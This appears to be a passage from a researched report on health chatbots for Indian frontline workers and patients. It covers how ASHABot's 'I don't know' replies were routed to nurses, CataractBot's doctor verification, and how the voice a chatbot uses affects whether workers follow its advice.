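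In a pilot from March to May 2024, Khushi Baby's field staff asked the bot 374 questions. It replied "I don't know" to 75 of them, or one in five. The staff judged 273 of the other 299 answers accurate and complete, 17 accurate but incomplete and 9 inaccurate, so 97% were accurate. Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in the government documents, such as inconsistent doses. Two doctors later rated samples of the answers and put their accuracy at 94% and 85%.

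Most of the pilot's refusals came from speech and translation errors, not missing knowledge. For example, the software translated "ASHA" as "hope", which the word also means in Hindi. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the Hindi question alongside the English translation and built a small dictionary of words that the software often misheard.

When the bot abstained, it asked the nurses whether they would answer the question. If the question was spoken, they received both the original recording and the transcript. A language model then combined their replies. It needed at least three relevant replies and adopted the most common answer. If there was a tie, it asked more nurses. The worker received the result without the nurses' names.

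### From 264 questions to 19 answers

The main trial ran for 107 days from May 2024 in Salumbar district.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages from workers | 1,761 |
| Clinical questions among them | 1,612 |
| Questions the bot answered itself | 1,348 |
| Questions that drew "I don't know" | 264 |
| Requests the bot sent to nurses | 6,915 |
| Requests the nurses accepted | 1,491 |
| Messages the nurses sent in reply | 788 |
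| Questions that reached a consensus answer | 19 |

Use was uneven. One worker sent 555 messages and two sent none, while one nurse wrote 244 of the 788 replies and three wrote none.

Workers therefore received nurses' answers to 7% of the questions the bot passed on. Nurses who replied took 31 hours on average, and a consensus answer took 59 hours. By then, workers had usually found the answer elsewhere and often overlooked the reply.

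The nurses' failure to reply explains only part of the shortfall. Questions received 2.3 replies on average. If the 15 nurses had replied at random at that rate, about 40% of the questions would have had the three replies the bot required. Only 7% reached consensus, so many replies were probably irrelevant, contradictory or concentrated on a few questions. The nurses wrote more than 40 messages for every answer that reached a worker.

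The consensus rule was a reasonable precaution because the nurses had limited training, but it left many questions unanswered. On the same assumption of random replies, a rule that accepted the first reply would have answered about 92% of the questions, and sooner. If each nurse is right about a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, the first reply would be right 80% of the time and the majority of three about 90% of the time. The consensus rule would then make the answers workers received about ten percentage points more accurate, but workers would lose more than half of the answers.

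### Why the nurses stayed silent

The trial gave the nurses unpaid work on top of a full job. Each nurse received 461 requests, more than four a day. Since the workers had only 264 questions for the nurses, the bot must have repeated many requests. The nurses sent 38% of their messages before work began at 9 a.m. and none after 5 p.m. They sent most of the rest during the day, with a peak at lunch. Most nurses saw no reason, financial or otherwise, to take part.

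The chatbot also added to the nurses' work by suggesting related questions after each answer. Workers sent 1,040 of their 1,761 messages by tapping on one of these suggestions. The suggestions helped workers learn, and introduced one worker to the term "toxoplasmosis", but they also led to advanced questions that the documents did not cover, which the bot passed to the nurses. By contrast, one nurse complained of "so many silly questions" from workers with years of experience.

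Fear of blame was the other main reason. Some nurses did not want a written record of not knowing something. One said that everyone would know, and that if the question was simple, "They will judge me." Most nurses therefore ignored questions they couldn't answer instead of replying "I don't know," which would have prompted the system to look elsewhere.

Many questions also lacked the details needed for a safe answer. One worker asked how long a pregnant woman can safely walk. A nurse did not answer because it depends on the pregnancy, and women at high risk may need bed rest. In person, she would have asked which patient the worker meant, but the bot did not allow follow-up questions. Listening to the recording sometimes helped. When the software transcribed "vajan" (weight) as "bhajan" (a devotional song), nurses who listened to the audio answered correctly. But nurses were reluctant to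 play recordings in public.

Finally, the nurses got no feedback on their answers. The bot thanked them in the same words whatever they wrote, even if it was wrong or "I do not know". The nurses wanted to know whether they had been right, and suggested that they should at least see other nurses' answers. Some did learn from the work. One asked a hospital doctor about eye donation and passed on what he told her. Another studied the symptoms of ectopic pregnancy on YouTube but never sent a reply, because she had no time to summarise a video.

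### How "I don't know" affected trust

Workers said they trusted ASHABot partly because it either gave accurate information or said that it did not know. They also tested it at first by asking questions they could already answer, and when they were unsure of a reply they checked it with a nurse, a doctor, a handbook or the internet. As the replies proved reliable, they gradually checked less. The early tests gave them feedback that many participants in the chatbot experiments never got, though only on subjects they knew well enough to judge.

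When ASHABot refused to answer an urgent question, workers went to another source. One had accidentally given an infant too much iron syrup, and when the bot could not help, she asked a senior health officer, who reassured her. Workers who knew part of the answer relied on that. One who wanted a list of hospitals offering free treatment sent people to the two she knew. Workers who were only curious dropped the question. In the film experiments described earlier, people with an AI that always answered almost stopped saying "I don't know". ASHABot's refusals left the workers aware that they still needed an answer.

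Refusals could also lower trust. When the bot replied "I don't know" to a spoken question, it showed the worker its transcript of her question so that she could rephrase. Some workers saw how badly the software had misheard them and became less confident that it could help. A few stopped asking critical questions by voice. One, who normally spoke to the bot, asked her nurse which vaccine to give because a misheard question might lead her to give the wrong one.

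That caution was sensible. Voice messages made up only 27% of all messages but about 38% of the questions that went to nurses. By these figures, the bot replied "I don't know" to roughly 21% of voice messages, compared with 13% of typed or tapped ones. Players in the betting game who saw errors in maths also lost trust in trivia answers, but these workers could see what had gone wrong and avoided the part of the system that caused it. Ramjee and colleagues do not say whether the workers took the errors as a sign that the bot was not made for people like them, as some Black users of voice assistants did.

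The bot showed workers a transcript of their question when it refused to answer, so they were less likely to notice a mishearing when it did answer. GPT-4 caught some of these errors because it had both the Hindi and the English text. When a question about a newborn's slow breathing ("saans") became one about a slow mother-in-law ("saas"), GPT-4 began its reply by pointing out a possible translation error. A wrong word that made sense in context would have been harder to catch.

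All of this evidence on trust comes from interviews. No group used a version of the bot that always answered, so the trial can't show how much the refusals added to trust. The researchers interviewed only active users, meaning workers who had asked at least 10 questions and nurses who had answered at least two. Khushi Baby had supplied the workers' phones and paid their data costs, so some workers may have been polite about its product.

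### When the bot and a nurse disagreed

Workers said that if the bot and their nurse gave different answers, they would lean towards the bot. They thought the nurses had only slightly more schooling than they did, and some had seen nurses make mistakes. One worker recalled a nurse giving a deworming drug to a woman three months pregnant, although it is usually given in the sixth month. The bot's welcome message also named the state health ministry as a partner, and one worker said that "whatever the government says is correct".

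Their actions were less clear. Ramjee and colleagues heard of only two cases in which the bot contradicted a worker's belief, both from the woman who used it most. She thought people should take iron tablets at night after food, but the bot recommended the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse, who agreed with her, and she kept her view. In the other case, the bot listed helping victims of violence among an ASHA's duties. She believed her job covered only health and did not ask anyone. The researchers judged the bot right both times.

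The iron tablet case shows a weakness in deferral. The worker consulted her supervisor when in doubt, as she had been trained to do, and became more certain of a mistaken belief. If the bot had declined to answer, it would have sent the question to nurses like her supervisor.

Privacy made it harder for supervisors to correct workers. Several workers asked the bot things they would not ask a nurse or doctor for fear of a scolding. One worker had given two babies each other's vaccines during a crowded session. The bot told her she could give the missed doses the following month, and she relaxed. Otherwise, she said, she would have visited the homes repeatedly to check on the children. She might never have asked a person, but the bot's answer replaced those visits and perhaps a conversation with someone who could have judged the risk.

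Passing questions to humans can discourage this openness. Some workers already held back because they thought a person was reading their messages. One typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she believed the man who had introduced her to the bot would see it. Another did not ask about domestic violence in case someone traced the question to her. Nurses received the recording of any spoken question the bot passed on, so they might have recognised the voice of a worker they supervised.

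### Doctors who checked every answer

CataractBot, a sister project built on the same software, serves cataract patients and the relatives who accompany them at an eye hospital in Bangalore. It replies immediately, before an expert has checked the answer, using documents that hospital staff have chosen, and labels the answer unverified. The patient's own surgeon then marks the answer right or wrong with one tap, adding a correction if necessary. Patient coordinators do the same for practical questions, such as those about insurance. If nobody responds within three hours, the question also goes to a second expert.

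Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested *CataractBot* with 49 patients and relatives, four doctors and two coordinators. The patients and relatives said they trusted the system because doctors and coordinators checked its answers. This evidence also comes from interviews without a comparison group, and the patients and relatives had already chosen to let these doctors operate on them or a family member.

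*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial that followed 318 patients and relatives for 24 weeks and showed that the checking could last.

| | ASHABot | CataractBot, larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 health workers | 318 patients and relatives |
| Experts | 15 nurse-midwives | 5 doctors and 2 coordinators |
| Experts' task | Write answers to questions the bot could not answer | Approve or correct every answer |
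| Result | Consensus on 7% of the questions passed on | Experts checked 92% of the answers |

Checking every answer took less work than answering only the hard questions. Patients asked 1,797 medical and practical questions, or about 11 a day, which left each of the seven experts with one or two. Most needed only a tap, although reminders and questions sent to a second expert added some work. Each question also had one responsible person who knew the patient, whereas a nurse in Rajasthan could expect one of 14 colleagues to reply instead.

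The experts' corrections also improved later answers, because a senior surgeon added the best ones to the documents. Experts rated 66% of the answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 85% in the last four. The bot made up an answer in only five cases. However, the experts often neglected questions about a particular patient, for which a general document is least useful, because correcting those answers would not reduce their future work.

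CataractBot's users were also easier to serve than the health workers, since 268 of the 318 chose English. The bot replied "I don't know" to about 13% of all questions, but to 19% of those in Indian languages and 27% of spoken ones. The patients who had the most trouble with the software therefore relied most on an expert to write an answer from scratch.

### Advice in the voice of a colleague or an official

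Trust in a chatbot's advice also depends on whom the advice seems to come from. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain tested this with 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan (*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, 2026, first released in 2025). The ASHAs had worked in the role for 15 years on average, and none had used a chatbot based on a language model.

The researchers made mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same advice in different voices. One was neutral. Another reported what most ASHAs in the area did, and a third described what a particular colleague had done ("Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said..."). The fourth cited the health department's guidelines in a formal tone. Each worker chose between the chatbots two at a time, then saw four pieces of advice and said whether she would follow them. Half of the advice was wrong. Two of the four questions were routine, such as when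 to give a vaccine, and two were contested, meaning that official guidance existed but often clashed with conditions in the villages.

| Voice | Times chosen, out of 61 | Followed right advice, routine | Followed wrong advice, routine | Followed right advice, contested | Followed wrong advice, contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
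| A colleague's story | 53 | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Health department | 11 | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

The chatbot that workers liked best, which presented its advice as a colleague's story, misled them most. They followed its advice almost regardless of whether it was right, and on contested questions nobody rejected its wrong advice. When the chatbot spoke as the health department, which workers liked less, they followed most of the right advice and rejected nearly all of the wrong advice. Each percentage rests on only 11 to 21 answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between following 7% and 100% of the wrong advice is too large to be due to chance.

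Interviews suggested why. The bot told one worker that a baby who missed the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but the bot added that a colleague from her health centre had advised the same, so she assumed the rule was new. Another worker said the official style made her slow down and compare the advice with what she knew, and "that's how I saw the mistake."

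There may also be a simpler explanation. Wrong advice in the official voice misstated guidelines that the workers had learned in training, so they could recognise it as false, but they couldn't check what Radhika had said. If so, the official voice helped because experienced workers could check its claims, and it might protect newer workers less.

The contested questions also raise doubts about what counts as right. In one, a woman wants to give birth in a hospital but her family objects. Under official guidance, the ASHA should keep counselling the family, and stopping was the wrong answer. A worker explained that some families are so aggressive that she can't push them, though the formal reply was that she should try anyway. The study scored her answer against the training manual. A worker who rejected the "right" advice might have been protecting her access to a household she would need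 to visit again. Wadhwa and colleagues recommend that chatbots consider whether a worker can carry out the advice, and that they change their voice to suit the situation.

The mock-ups could not show whether the workers would have acted on the advice or kept using a chatbot that one of them compared to being checked on. ASHABot itself used both a friendly and an official voice. Its WhatsApp name described it as a female friend of ASHAs, and its welcome message cited the health ministry. Naming a government partner once, at the start, seems to have raised trust in every later answer, whereas an official tone in each reply made workers stop and think.

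The same problem could arise when the bot passes questions to nurses. A reply that summarises what several local nurses said resembles the "what most ASHAs do" voice, and workers followed wrong advice in that voice 80% of the time on contested questions. The bot would send nurses such questions if the documents had no clear answer.

### What deferral needs

A system can be designed to take up less of experts' time. Ramjee and colleagues suggest limiting the number of daily requests to each nurse and letting workers rephrase a misheard question before it goes to anyone. Asking three nurses in turn instead of all 15 would reduce requests further, but it would take longer if the three did not reply. As nurses' answers are added to the documents, the bot should need to ask less often, as happened in Bangalore.

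Paying nurses to answer questions would make the work part of their job. Ramjee and colleagues mention an earlier project that paid health staff to answer patients' questions through a chatbot, but say that nobody knows whether such payments can last. Paying per answer could also encourage guessing, so nurses would need to be paid for promptly replying "I don't know" as well.

Nurses also need protection from blame. Hiding their names from the workers was not enough, because the nurses feared what others would see on the record. A few felt that pooling answers reduced their personal liability, which suggests that protection can work if nurses believe in it. Some workers and nurses had sent as many messages as they could because they thought someone was grading them. Supervisors would have to promise not to use the logs for evaluation, and keep that promise.

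Speed matters most during a home visit. One worker used the bot while sitting with an anaemic pregnant woman who wanted to know what to eat, and an answer 59 hours later would have been useless. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* reported in 2025 that 869 ASHAs had joined and sent more than 24,000 messages, and that nurses' answers came back "within hours". It does not give the share of questions that got an answer, so it is unclear whether the wider service solved the problem or whether "within hours" only describes how it is meant to work.

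Other projects have experts write replies in advance. *MATRI* (2026), a paper on a maternal-health chatbot for Indian users, describes a system that recognises high-risk questions and answers them with prewritten replies. Users do not have to wait for a nurse, and the experts can word the replies carefully. But the replies cover only the dangers that experts foresaw, and the system must recognise danger even when a question is misspelt or misheard.

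Humans still supervise AI in other health projects. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a chatbot about menstrual health, found that staff had to keep reviewing conversations and updating the documents to keep it safe, and that this limits how far it can grow. Khushi Baby is testing an AI call centre that phones families and passes some cases to staff, and promises "a human on every escalation". Microsoft's *HealthBots* reports that the company's group has extended the CataractBot approach to cancer and diabetic eye disease. Wadhwani AI's *An AI Assistant for Frontline Health Workers* reports 14,671 queries from 801 users of HealthVaani, an assistant for ASHAs and nurse-midwives in six states. None of these accounts reports how often a user who needed a human got one, or how long it took.

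Someone also has to check whether the expert is right. Majority voting catches a mistake that only one nurse makes, but not one that all of them learned in the same course, and nurses could well share a mistaken belief, such as that iron should be taken at night. Doctors can be wrong or disagree too. As CataractBot's documents grew, they included conflicting recommendations from different surgeons. A chatbot could help nurses check their answers, and ARMMAN's *Q3 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026) describes one that supports nurse-midwives with high-risk pregnancies. But if nurses used a similar model to answer the questions that ASHABot could not, their agreement would no longer be independent evidence that an answer was right.

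The women and families whom the workers advise have the least chance to check the bot's answers. After the bot explained that a contraceptive injection does not cause infertility, one worker showed its answer to two hesitant women, and both came for the injection the next morning. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) found that some of the 20 ASHAs in their study similarly wanted to play audio from a chatbot built for training to families. They argue that a woman's informed refusal is also a legitimate outcome, so the number who agree to an injection can't show whether the advice was good. In ASHABot's trial, doctors approved the nurses' answers before adding them to the documents, but consensus replies went straight to the workers. The doctors' check therefore protected later users more than the worker who had asked, or her patient.
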